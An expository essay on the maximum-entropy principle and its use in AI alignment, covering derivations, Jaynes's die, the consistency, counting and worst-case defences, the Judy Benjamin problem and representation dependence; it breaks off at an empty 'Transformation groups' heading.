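# Maximum-entropy reasoning in AI alignment: where it is well founded and where it rests on arbitrary choices

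## Entropy, constraints and the maximum-entropy rule

The maximum-entropy principle is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information doesn't determine them. The rule is to choose, from all the probability distributions that fit the information, the one with the greatest entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a way of understanding statistical mechanics, which explains heat and the behaviour of gases through the statistics of molecules. He then recommended it for inference in general, and it later spread into statistics, language processing and machine learning.

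Researchers also use the maximum-entropy rule in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Nobody can write those intentions down in full, so developers train systems on substitutes such as scores, ratings or examples of good behaviour. A system that does well on the substitute may still pursue something else. Alignment researchers often need probabilities for things they have little evidence about, such as what a person values given a few of their choices, when humans will correct a system, or which of many possible goals training will produce. Maximising entropy gives a definite answer in each case, but it is often hard to tell how much of that answer comes from the evidence and how much from the way someone set up the calculation.

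### Entropy

Take an uncertain quantity x with a finite list of possible values, and write p(x) for the probability of each. The entropy of the distribution is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. The quantity −log p(x) is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less probable, so entropy is the average surprise that a person with these probabilities should expect. The base of the logarithm sets only the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm, written ln, gives units called nats.

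A fair coin has an entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. With n possibilities, the maximum entropy is log n, reached only when each possibility has probability 1/n. A person who knows only the list of possibilities and maximises entropy therefore follows the much older principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to tell apart.

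Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not how far apart the values are. A die that shows only 1 or 6, with equal probability, has the same entropy as one that shows only 3 or 4, with equal probability.

### The rule as an optimisation problem

Usually one knows more than the list of possibilities, and this knowledge can enter as a constraint, a condition the distribution must meet. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, restricted the method to what he called testable information, meaning information that any proposed distribution can be checked against by a definite procedure. "The quantity is below 6" is testable, and so is a stated average. His example of untestable information is a report that a certain Jones "was very pleased" at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. The report is relevant evidence if Jones is a good judge, but no one knows how to check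 a distribution against it.

The most common kind of constraint is a known average. Suppose one knows that some function f(x) has the average F. The problem is then to maximise H(p) subject to two conditions:

Σ p(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) f(x) = F.

The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which brings in one extra unknown for each condition and so turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Call the unknowns α and λ, and form

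L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + α[Σ p(x) − 1] + λ[Σ p(x) f(x) − F].

At the maximum, a small change in any single p(x) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

−ln p(x) − 1 + α + λ f(x) = 0.

Solving for p(x) gives p(x) = exp(α − 1) · exp(λ f(x)). The first factor is the same for every x, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Replacing it by 1/Z gives the general solution:

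p(x) = exp(λ f(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ exp(λ f(x)).

The last step is to find the λ that makes the average of f equal F, usually by computer. The second derivative of L with respect to p(x) is −1/p(x), which is always negative, so the solution is the only maximum. With several known averages, the derivation is the same except that λ f(x) becomes a sum λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …, abbreviated λ·f(x). Most of the formulas that alignment researchers derive from the principle have the form p(x) ∝ exp(λ·f(x)), where ∝ means "proportional to".

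Jaynes pointed out that if a new piece of information only repeats what the distribution already implied, its λ is zero and the distribution does not change, so there is no need to check beforehand whether the constraints overlap. He also noted that if the constraints contradict one another, the equations have no solution. But on his account the user must still make sure that the equations include all the relevant information, and the mathematics cannot show whether any is missing.

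### Jaynes's die

Jaynes illustrated the maximum-entropy rule with a die in his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. Someone tosses the die a very large number of times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign each face a probability for the next toss.

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. The die might show only fours and fives, each with probability 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. It might show a six with probability 0.7 and a one with probability 0.3, for 0.61 nats. Both match the reported average, but both give zero probability to faces that the average does not rule out. Here f(x) is the number of spots, so the maximum-entropy solution is p(x) ∝ exp(λx). Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* gives λ ≈ 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable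 as the one below it. This distribution has an entropy of 1.61 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die.

| Face | Fair die | Maximum entropy, average 4.5 | Bayesian updating, average 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.342 |

The last column comes from a dispute over how to read the problem. The reported average describes past tosses, but the constraint applies to probabilities for the next one. Jaynes moved from one to the other by interpreting the data as a constraint. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jos Uffink saw no particular reason to do that. Someone who uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would more naturally treat the reported average as data. Van Enk (2014), in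 *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, did this for a very long run of tosses. He started with a prior (a distribution held before seeing the evidence) spread evenly over all the ways the die might be loaded, discarded every loading whose long-run average differs from 4.5, and averaged over the rest.

The two answers are close, and van Enk thinks it futile to argue over which is more reasonable, because the standard deviation of his own estimate for the sixth face is about 0.2. They differ qualitatively when the reported average is 3.5. Maximising entropy then gives every face a probability of one sixth, as if there had been no report. Updating gives faces 3 and 4 a probability of 0.193 each, and faces 1 and 6 a probability of 0.141 each. The comparison shows that treating a reported fact as a constraint is a decision. It does not show that Jaynes was wrong, because the even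 prior over loadings is also a choice.

### Which constraint gives which distribution

The same derivation works for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums. Several of the most familiar distributions in statistics are maximum-entropy distributions for simple constraints.

| Possible values | What one knows | Maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a to b | Only the range | Uniform: p(x) = 1/(b − a) |
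| Numbers from 0 upwards | The mean, μ | Exponential: p(x) = (1/μ) exp(−x/μ) |
| Whole steps 1, 2, 3, … | The mean, m | Geometric: p(t) = (1/m)(1 − 1/m)^(t − 1) |
| All real numbers | The mean, μ, and the variance, σ² | Gaussian: p(x) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) |

Each row follows from the general formula. For the exponential, f(x) = x, so p(x) ∝ exp(λx). The total probability is finite only if λ is negative, and DSPRelated's *Maximum Entropy Distributions* derives λ = −1/μ from the known mean. For the Gaussian, or bell curve, knowing the mean and variance is equivalent to knowing the averages of x and x², so the exponent is quadratic in x, and completing the square gives the usual form.

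The geometric distribution is the exponential's counterpart in discrete time. If an event takes ten steps to happen on average, the distribution gives the first step a probability of 10% and each later step 90% of the probability of the one before. The chance that the event happens at the next step is 10% however long one has waited.

When the range has no upper limit, the rule may give no answer. If we know only that a quantity is positive, no distribution has the maximum entropy, because there is always another with more. Knowing the mean as well ensures that a maximum exists for positive quantities, but not for quantities that can take any real value, because the variance can still grow without limit.

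In these cases the user has to supply a constraint to get any distribution, and the kind of constraint determines the shape. Suppose a quantity is at least 1 and the user knows the average of its logarithm instead of its own average. Then f(x) = log x, and the maximum-entropy solution is a power law, p(x) ∝ x^λ, which has a far heavier tail than the exponential distribution that maximises entropy when the average is fixed. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the median is about 6.9 and the chance of a value above 100 is roughly 1 in 22,000. For a power law with the same median, that chance is almost 1 in 5.

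### Relative entropy and the base measure

So far every possible value has counted equally before any constraint came in. The more general version of the rule drops this assumption, and to state it one needs a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The relative entropy of p with respect to a reference distribution q, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

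Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Its value also depends on which distribution serves as the reference. The relative entropy of the nine-in-ten coin with respect to the fair coin is 0.531 bits, while that of the fair coin with respect to the nine-in-ten coin is 0.737 bits.

When q is uniform over n possibilities, q(x) = 1/n and the formula reduces to

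D(p‖q) = log n − H(p).

Because log n is fixed, making H(p) as large as possible is the same as making D(p‖q) as small as possible. Plain entropy maximisation is thus one case of a wider rule, which is to stay as close as the constraints allow to a reference q. The reference plays the part of a base measure, the weighting of possibilities that counts as "no information", and it passes straight into the solution:

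p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(λ·f(x)).

With no constraints, the solution is q itself. For example, applying plain entropy to the eleven possible totals of two dice gives each total a probability of 1/11. Weighting each total by the number of ways the dice can produce it gives the correct answer for fair dice, in which 7 is six times as probable as 2.

Continuous quantities require a base measure. Jaynes showed that if one packs discrete points ever more closely, the resulting expression is −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx, where m(x) describes how densely the points lie. The continuous rows in the table above all use a constant m(x). As Jaynes acknowledged, "The conclusions, evidently, will depend on which measure we adopt." He regarded this dependence as the principle's main shortcoming and proposed a way to repair it for some problems. The choice of measure affects whether an answer stays the same when the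 possibilities are described differently.

### Choosing beliefs and choosing actions

In every example so far, someone has used the rule to decide what to believe. Alignment researchers also use it to decide how an artificial agent should behave, which they describe using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a warehouse robot's position and battery level, and takes an action, such as turning left. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A reward function R represents a goal by scoring states or actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent aims for a high expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward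 now and R₁ is the reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

An agent that simply maximises expected reward has no need to act at random, since always taking the best action does at least as well. Designers can make it act at random by adding entropy to its objective. In a single decision with rewards R(a), the agent then maximises

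Σ π(a) R(a) + τ H(π),

where τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. The Lagrange calculation gives

π(a) ∝ exp(R(a)/τ).

This is the same formula as for the die, with reward in place of spots and 1/τ in place of λ. If one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, the agent picks the better one almost always at a temperature of 0.1, 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 52% at a temperature of 10.

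Because the two uses share a formula, it is easy to apply an argument for one to the other, where it may not hold. For the die, λ comes from a reported average, and the probabilities describe someone's uncertainty about the next toss, which more tosses could show to be badly wrong. For the robot, the designer picks the temperature, and the probabilities describe what the robot will do. They are not estimates that could be right or wrong, and the designer may know every reward exactly and have no uncertainty at all. Such a policy therefore has to be justified by its effects. For instance, a robot that sometimes tries inferior actions learns more about its surroundings. Jaynes's reason for spreading out a belief is that anything narrower would assume more than one knows, which gives a designer no reason to make a robot act at random.

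## Three defences of maximising entropy

Jaynes's reason for spreading out a belief depends on entropy being the right measure of how much a belief assumes. Defenders of maximising entropy give three arguments: that other rules give inconsistent answers, that most data sequences that fit a constraint have nearly the maximum-entropy frequencies, and that the maximum-entropy distribution gives a forecaster the best guarantee against large losses. Critics mostly attack the premises of these arguments, but they also object that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayes's theorem.

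### Consistency

In 1957 Jaynes called the maximum-entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". He relied on Claude Shannon's theorem that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty, apart from the choice of unit, that varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and comes out the same whether someone settles a question at once or in stages. But a theorem about how to measure uncertainty does not establish that people should be as uncertain as the constraints allow.

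In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to close this gap by placing requirements on the rule itself. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five:

- The rule gives a single answer.
- Relabelling the possibilities makes no difference.
- If the possibilities fall into separate groups, it makes no difference whether one works within each group or on the whole list.
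- If there is separate information about two separate systems, it makes no difference whether one treats them apart or together.
- With no information, every possibility gets the same probability.

Shore and Johnson concluded that only maximising entropy meets these requirements. Others reached similar results from different starting points, and Paris (1998) argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single principle of common sense is enough.

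The requirement about separate systems has caused most of the trouble. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. On a weaker reading of the requirement, a whole family of rules passes. Each rule in the family maximises

(Σ p(x)^c)^(1/(1 − c))

for some positive number c, and ordinary entropy is the limiting case as c approaches 1. Maximising the Rényi entropies, another generalisation of Shannon's measure, gives the same answers.

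An example with two coins shows how the readings differ. Suppose someone knows that each coin lands heads 70% of the time and knows nothing about any link between them. Maximising ordinary entropy makes the coins independent, so both land heads with probability 0.49 and both land tails with probability 0.09. With c = 2, the probabilities are 0.45 for two heads, 0.05 for two tails and 0.25 for each mixed result. Each coin still lands heads 70% of the time, as it does when treated alone, so this result satisfies the weaker reading. But the coins are no longer independent, because the probability of heads on the second rises to 0.83 if the first lands tails.

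Shore and Johnson's proof assumes that the joint distribution is the product of the separate ones. *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (Dill, 2020) defends that step, arguing that if no data connect two events, their probabilities should multiply. Jizba and Korbel reply that having no information about a link is different from having information that there is no link. They are right, but their point doesn't support c = 2, which assumes a negative link of a definite size without any evidence.

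The alternatives are more attractive when we already know that the parts of a system depend strongly on one another. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, show that the product assumption makes the effective number of states grow exponentially as parts are added. This is false of many strongly correlated systems, for which they recommend the wider family. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, wants one rule for every subject and defends the ordinary form partly because independence has a privileged role in science. Researchers still disagree about the Rényi entropies. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, deny that these entropies meet Shore and Johnson's requirements at all, while *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes a further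 axiom that selects them.

Ordinary entropy therefore follows from consistency only for people who treat things as independent until they have evidence of a link, which is usually a sensible default. But the requirements about relabelling and equal probabilities apply only after someone has listed the possibilities, so they don't help in drawing up the list.

### Counting

The counting defence starts from data. For example, suppose a spinner can land on 1, 2 or 3. Someone spins it 12 times and reports only that the average was 2.25, so the total was 27. Five combinations of 12 results have that total, but some can occur in many more orders than others.

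| Ones | Twos | Threes | Possible sequences | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 220 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3,960 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 16,632 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18,480 | 42.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 3,960 | 9.2% |

The maximum-entropy distribution with an average of 2.25 gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. Over 12 spins, the expected counts are 2.6 ones, 3.8 twos and 5.6 threes, which fall between the two most common rows.

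The general argument uses the multinomial formula. The number of sequences of length N that contain n₁ ones, n₂ twos and n₃ threes is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! n₃!).

For large N, Stirling's approximation for factorials gives ln W ≈ N·H(f), where f is the list of frequencies n₁/N, n₂/N and n₃/N. The number of sequences therefore grows exponentially with N times the entropy, so when N is large, a slightly higher entropy means far more sequences. Among all sequences of 12,000 spins that average 2.25, about 95% have between 21.2% and 22.0% ones.

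The step from "most sequences" to "probably" is justified only if all sequences were equally likely before the report. For the spinner, this means that it is fair and its spins are independent. A fair spinner produces a total of 27 in 12 spins about 8% of the time, so the short run gives no reason to doubt the assumption. But the chance that a fair spinner averages 2.25 over 12,000 spins is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Anyone who saw that average would conclude that the spinner was biased, and would then have no reason to count its sequences equally. The counting argument is most decisive for long runs, where an unexpected average is also the strongest evidence against the assumption it depends on.

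Starting instead from a uniform prior over all possible biases, as van Enk does, gives probabilities of 0.188, 0.375 and 0.438 when the long-run average is 2.25.

A defender can accept that the starting weights matter and include them explicitly. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) explains that if each spin has known starting probabilities q, the most probable frequencies f are those that minimise the relative entropy D(f‖q) within the constraint. Counting is therefore a good argument for staying close to q when there is independent reason to believe in q, as there is for two fair dice.

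Graham Wallis suggested a version of the argument to Jaynes in 1962 that does not mention repeated trials. In it, someone scatters a huge number of tiny, equal portions of probability at random among the possibilities, and starts again whenever the result violates a constraint. The most likely result that satisfies the constraints is the maximum-entropy distribution. The argument therefore applies to one-off events, but the scattering is imaginary, and it gives each possibility an equal chance of receiving each portion. Someone who doubts that the possibilities deserve equal weight will also doubt that assumption.

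### The worst case

The worst-case defence needs no assumption about which sequences are likely. A forecaster announces a distribution q, and when the outcome x occurs, the log loss is −ln q(x), the same measure of surprise that entropy averages. The loss is infinite if the forecaster gave x zero probability. If the forecaster knows only that the true distribution fits the constraints, the forecast that minimises the largest possible expected loss is the maximum-entropy distribution. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

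For constraints on averages, the proof is short. The maximum-entropy forecast has the form p*(x) = exp(λ f(x))/Z, so its log loss is ln Z − λ f(x). Every distribution that fits the constraint gives f the same average, F, so the expected loss is always ln Z − λF, which equals the entropy of p*. Since p* itself fits the constraint, it could be the true distribution, and any other forecast would then have a higher expected loss. The largest expected loss of any other forecast is therefore higher than that of p*.

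For the spinner with a true average of 2.25, the two most extreme possibilities are that it never lands on 1, with probabilities (0, 0.75, 0.25), and that it never lands on 2, with probabilities (0.375, 0, 0.625). Every other distribution with that average is a mixture of these two, so the largest expected loss occurs at one of them.

| Forecast for 1, 2 and 3 | Expected log loss if it never lands on 1 | Expected log loss if it never lands on 2 |
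|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy: 0.216, 0.318, 0.466 | 1.051 | 1.051 |
| Equal: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Bayesian updating: 0.188, 0.375, 0.438 | 0.942 | 1.144 |

The Bayesian forecast has the highest worst-case loss of the three. But its expected loss, averaged over the biases that fit the constraints, is 1.043, slightly below that of maximum entropy. Which forecast is better depends on whether one has reason to fear the worst case or trusts the even prior. Grünwald and Dawid do not take a side, and they warn that every approach that prepares for the worst case has its own problems. The worst-case guarantee also fails if the true distribution does not fit the constraints.

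A further objection is that few people care about log loss. It is the right measure for someone designing a code, because an outcome with probability 2^(−k) needs a codeword of about k bits, and for a gambler who reinvests all winnings, but it is often wrong for someone who has to act. Suppose an agent bets on one outcome of the spinner and earns a reward of 1 if the bet is right. The most probable outcome under the maximum-entropy distribution is 3, so an agent that maximises expected reward under that distribution always bets on 3. If the spinner never lands on 1, the agent wins only 25% of the time. Under Grünwald and Dawid's method for this kind of loss, the agent instead bets on 3 with probability ⅔ and on 2 with probability ⅓, and wins 41.7% of the time whichever permitted distribution is true.

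The same thing happens with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the most it could have expected had it known the true distribution. Always betting on 3 risks a regret of 0.5, because the true distribution might be one where betting on 2 wins 75% of the time. An agent that bets on 3 with probability 5/9 and on 2 with probability 4/9 never has a regret above 0.28. The maximum-entropy forecast spreads probability over the outcomes, but an agent that uses it to choose the single best action doesn't hedge.

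Grünwald and Dawid show that, under fairly general conditions, each loss has its own entropy, and the worst-case argument works for that loss if one maximises the matching entropy. For the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities, the entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)², and the safest forecast for the spinner becomes 0.208, 0.333 and 0.458. For bets like the one above, the entropy is 1 minus the highest probability. Maximising it leaves outcomes 2 and 3 tied as the best bet, so the agent must also randomise between them in the right proportions to get the worst-case guarantee.

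One might reply that log loss is the harshest of the usual measures. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) notes that it is an upper bound on any proper loss, meaning any loss that rewards forecasters for reporting their real probabilities. The bound is useful when the log loss is small. For the spinner, the guaranteed loss is 1.051 nats, or about 1.5 bits, which is useless as a bound on how often a bet goes wrong because that rate can't exceed 1.

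### Judy Benjamin and Bayesian conditioning

All three defences concern choosing a distribution once the constraints are in place. Updating on later information raises a separate difficulty. Bayesians update by conditioning. When they learn that an event has happened, they rule out everything incompatible with it and keep the relative probabilities of what remains. Minimising relative entropy from one's old beliefs extends this to information that is not an event, such as new odds. In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example in which this extension looks wrong.

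Private Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. She may be in Blue (friendly) territory or Red (enemy) territory, and each is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of ¼. Just before her radio goes dead, her headquarters tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

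| Area | Before the message | Common intuition | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, Headquarters Company | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Blue, Second Company | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.350 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.117 |

Van Fraassen's audiences overwhelmingly thought the message was irrelevant to whether Judy was in Blue territory, but minimising relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 0.5 to about 0.533. Uneven odds within Red move Judy away from her old beliefs by an amount proportional to the probability of Red, so she can stay slightly closer to them by lowering that probability. The resulting relative entropy is only slightly smaller, at 0.0633 nats compared with 0.0654 if the probability of Blue stays at 0.5.

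The direction of the shift matters more than its size. Any odds other than 1 to 1 make Blue more probable. In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) ask what Judy should do if she knows that such a message is coming but not which odds it will contain. It seems that, even before hearing the message, she should become more confident that she is in Blue territory.

The intuitive answer also faces an objection, which van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams. If the odds are 0 to 1, headquarters has in effect told Judy that she is not in Red's Headquarters Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue should be ⅔. Minimising relative entropy gives this result, but a rule that always leaves Blue at ½ does not.

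Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by applying ordinary conditioning to a larger set of possibilities that includes what headquarters might believe about Judy's position. They assume that headquarters would have reported its odds within Red whatever it knew, and they give Judy an even prior over headquarters' possible beliefs. The probability of Blue then stays at ½. They admit that both assumptions are choices, and that a prior that is even over a different description of those beliefs could be far from even over theirs. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, holds that an intuitive approach to the case supports maximum entropy, and that opponents of maximum entropy misapply assumptions about independence. The story leaves out why headquarters sent that message and what else it might have said, so it does not settle the matter.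 Minimising relative entropy gives an answer without that information, which seems a good reason to distrust the answer.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had already found the same conflict in a more general form, and Shimony defended their result against a reply in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973). With no information about the spinner, someone who maximises entropy gives each outcome a probability of ⅓. Suppose this person plans to maximise entropy again after any report of the spinner's long-run average. A reported average of 2 would leave the probability of outcome 2 at ⅓, and any other average would lower it. But a Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might have after the report, weighted by how likely each report is. Since none of those later probabilities exceeds ⅓, they can average ⅓ only if the person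 is already certain, without evidence, that the long-run average will be 2.

### Sample averages as exact constraints

The conflict between maximum entropy and conditioning is more serious because, in practice, observed averages usually become constraints, as with Jaynes's die. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's argument for equating the expected value with the sample average unsatisfactory, and examines other rules for turning data into constraints. On this analysis, whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning at all depends on which rule one picks.

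The usual rule does not account for sample size. An average of 2.25 over 12 spins has a standard error of about 0.23, so the spinner could easily be fair. The same average over 12,000 spins rules that out. Yet maximising entropy with the average fixed at 2.25 gives probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466 in both cases. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) notes that Jaynes knew of the problem and offered three ways of handling it, the first of which was to ignore it and treat the measured values as exact.

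One fix is to put the preference for high entropy in the prior. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) presents maximum-entropy reasoning as a special case of Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours high-entropy distributions. Larger samples can then carry more weight, as they normally do, and enough data can override the preference. But the user must also choose how strong the preference is.

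Objective Bayesians, who think that evidence fixes rational degrees of belief much more tightly than ordinary Bayesians allow, have a different reply. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) states three norms. Degrees of belief should be probabilities, should match the evidence about physical probabilities, and should otherwise "equivocate sufficiently" between the basic propositions that a person can express. On this view a sample can supply a range for the average instead of an exact value, and one then maximises entropy within that range. If the range runs two standard errors either side of the sample average, 12 spins place the true average between about 1.8 and 2.7, which includes 2, so the answer is ⅓ for each outcome. With 12,000 spins the range is narrow and the answer is close to the usual one. This deals with sample size, but the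 width of the range is another choice, and the data have no effect until the range excludes 2.

Objective Bayesians disagree about the conflict with conditioning. Caticha treats Bayes's rule as a special case of minimising relative entropy, and the two agree whenever the new information is that some event has happened, as with odds of 0 to 1 in Judy's case. Jon Williamson gives up conditioning as a general rule and holds that people should work out their beliefs afresh from all their evidence, even when the result differs from conditioning. His position is consistent, but it means accepting that someone may know in advance which way their beliefs will move, as Judy does. Williamson's third norm also makes the answer depend on which propositions count as basic, and people who describe the same situation in different languages may disagree about that.

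## How the answer depends on the description of the possibilities

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that an object is colourful and gives no other information. A person who lists two possibilities, colourful and not colourful, and maximises entropy will answer ½. A person who instead describes objects by three properties, red, blue and green, has eight combinations. The object is colourful in seven of them, so this person answers ⅞. Halpern and Koller use this example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* to introduce representation dependence, a change in the answer caused only by describing the same possibilities differently.

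To make the idea exact, they define when a translation from one description to another is faithful. A translation f turns each event in the first description into an event in the second and preserves "not" and "or", so f(not S) is not f(S), and f(S or T) is f(S) or f(T). It is faithful if S implies T exactly when f(S) implies f(T). Translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful, but translating both "tall" and "heavy" as "large" is not, because it rules out objects that are tall but not heavy. A method of inference is representation independent if, for every faithful translation, it draws a conclusion from a set of constraints exactly when it draws the translated conclusion from the translated constraints.

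Adding information doesn't necessarily stop the answer from depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we learn that half of all birds fly, and want the probability that some animal is a bird. If we describe the animal by the properties "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations, and maximising entropy gives ½. If we instead use "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three, since every flying bird is a bird, and the answer is ⅔.

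### Cubes and chords

With continuous quantities, the problem arises even if everyone agrees on what the possibilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an example adapted from van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that a cube has a side of at most ½ foot. If side length is uniformly distributed, the probability is ½. But these are also the cubes with a face area of at most ¼ square foot and a volume of at most ⅛ cubic foot, so the probability is ¼ if area is uniform and ⅛ if volume is. More generally, a uniform distribution over the kth power of the side gives 2^(−k), which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on k.

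Maximising entropy can't settle which quantity should be uniform, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the variable. Write h(X) for −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, and let y be a smooth one-to-one function of x. A short interval of x must have the same probability as the matching interval of y, so the density of y is p(x)/|dy/dx|. Substituting this into the formula for h(Y) gives

h(Y) = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/|dy/dx|) dx = h(X) + E log|dy/dx|,

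where E means the average over the distribution of x. Converting feet to metres adds the same constant to the entropy of every distribution, which makes no difference to which one is largest. For the cubes, however, y = x³ and dy/dx = 3x², so the extra term depends on the distribution, and the ranking reverses.

| Distribution of cubes | Entropy in terms of side length (nats) | Entropy in terms of volume (nats) |
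|---|---|---|
| Side length uniform | 0 | −0.90 |
| Volume uniform | −0.43 | 0 |

Joseph Bertrand published the most famous problem of this kind in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a chord of a circle, drawn at random, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) sets out Bertrand's three answers.

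| How to choose the chord | What is uniform | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one end and choose a direction | Angle, over 180°, of which the middle 60° give longer chords | ⅓ |
| Choose a point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | Distance from the centre | ½ |
| Choose any point in the circle as the midpoint | Area, of which the inner quarter gives longer chords | ¼ |

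All three methods treat every direction around the circle alike. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) holds that indifference requires only this symmetry here, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with that symmetry. Critics raise the same objection to forecasting an AI system's goals by counting the possible ones.

### What a representation-independent method must give up

Halpern and Koller prove that any rule that could replace maximum entropy and avoid this problem would have to give up a great deal. They define a method of inference broadly, as one that selects some of the distributions satisfying given constraints and concludes whatever is true of all those it selected. This includes pure deduction, which selects every such distribution, and maximising entropy, which selects only one. They also assume that the method works for lists of possibilities of every finite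 size, and that if it works for two systems separately, it works for the two together.

Their theorem for certain information covers constraints that only assign probability 1 to some event. From these, a representation-independent method can infer that another event has probability 1 or 0 if that follows logically. Otherwise it can infer only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

Another theorem covers methods that accept constraints of the form "the probability of S is between α and β". Such a method cannot be representation independent if, when it has constraints on only one of two systems, it treats the two as independent, so that Pr(S and T) = Pr(S) × Pr(T) for any event S in the first and T in the second.

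The example of colours shows why such results are hard to avoid. Suppose an object can have at most one colour, and a method with no information gives "colourful" probability α, strictly between 0 and 1. One faithful translation turns "colourful" into "red", so red must also have probability α. By the same reasoning, blue and green must each have probability α. But another faithful translation turns "colourful" into "red, blue or green", which must then have probability α as well. Since the colours exclude one another, 3α = α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

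When the constraints are themselves probabilistic, the theorems allow a representation-independent method to do slightly more than deduce. For example, it can strengthen "at least ¼" to "at least ⅓" and otherwise only deduce. Halpern and Koller claimed a stronger result in 1995, but Manfred Jaeger showed that the claim was wrong. To exclude methods like the one above, they need a stronger requirement, which they call robustness, under which linking a system to a second one, without ruling out anything about the first, should not change any conclusions about the first. A robust method can do essentially nothing but deduce if it accepts constraints giving a range for a probability, can combine any constraints it accepts, and still accepts them when someone adds another system.

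Shore and Johnson's consistency defence of maximum entropy singles out ordinary entropy by requiring the probabilities of unconnected systems to multiply. The theorem about independence shows that this requirement rules out representation independence, so anyone who accepts their defence must also accept that the answer depends on how the possibilities are described.

Halpern and Koller think this dependence on the description is partly reasonable, since the choice of a description can carry information about the world. But they imagine two agents with different sensors, neither of which has made any observations. It would be odd if the agents disagreed about the distance to a tree only because their sensors led them to use different vocabularies. They conclude that a method should give the same answer under the translations that seem reasonable for the problem. Someone still has to decide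 which translations are reasonable.

### Transformation groups

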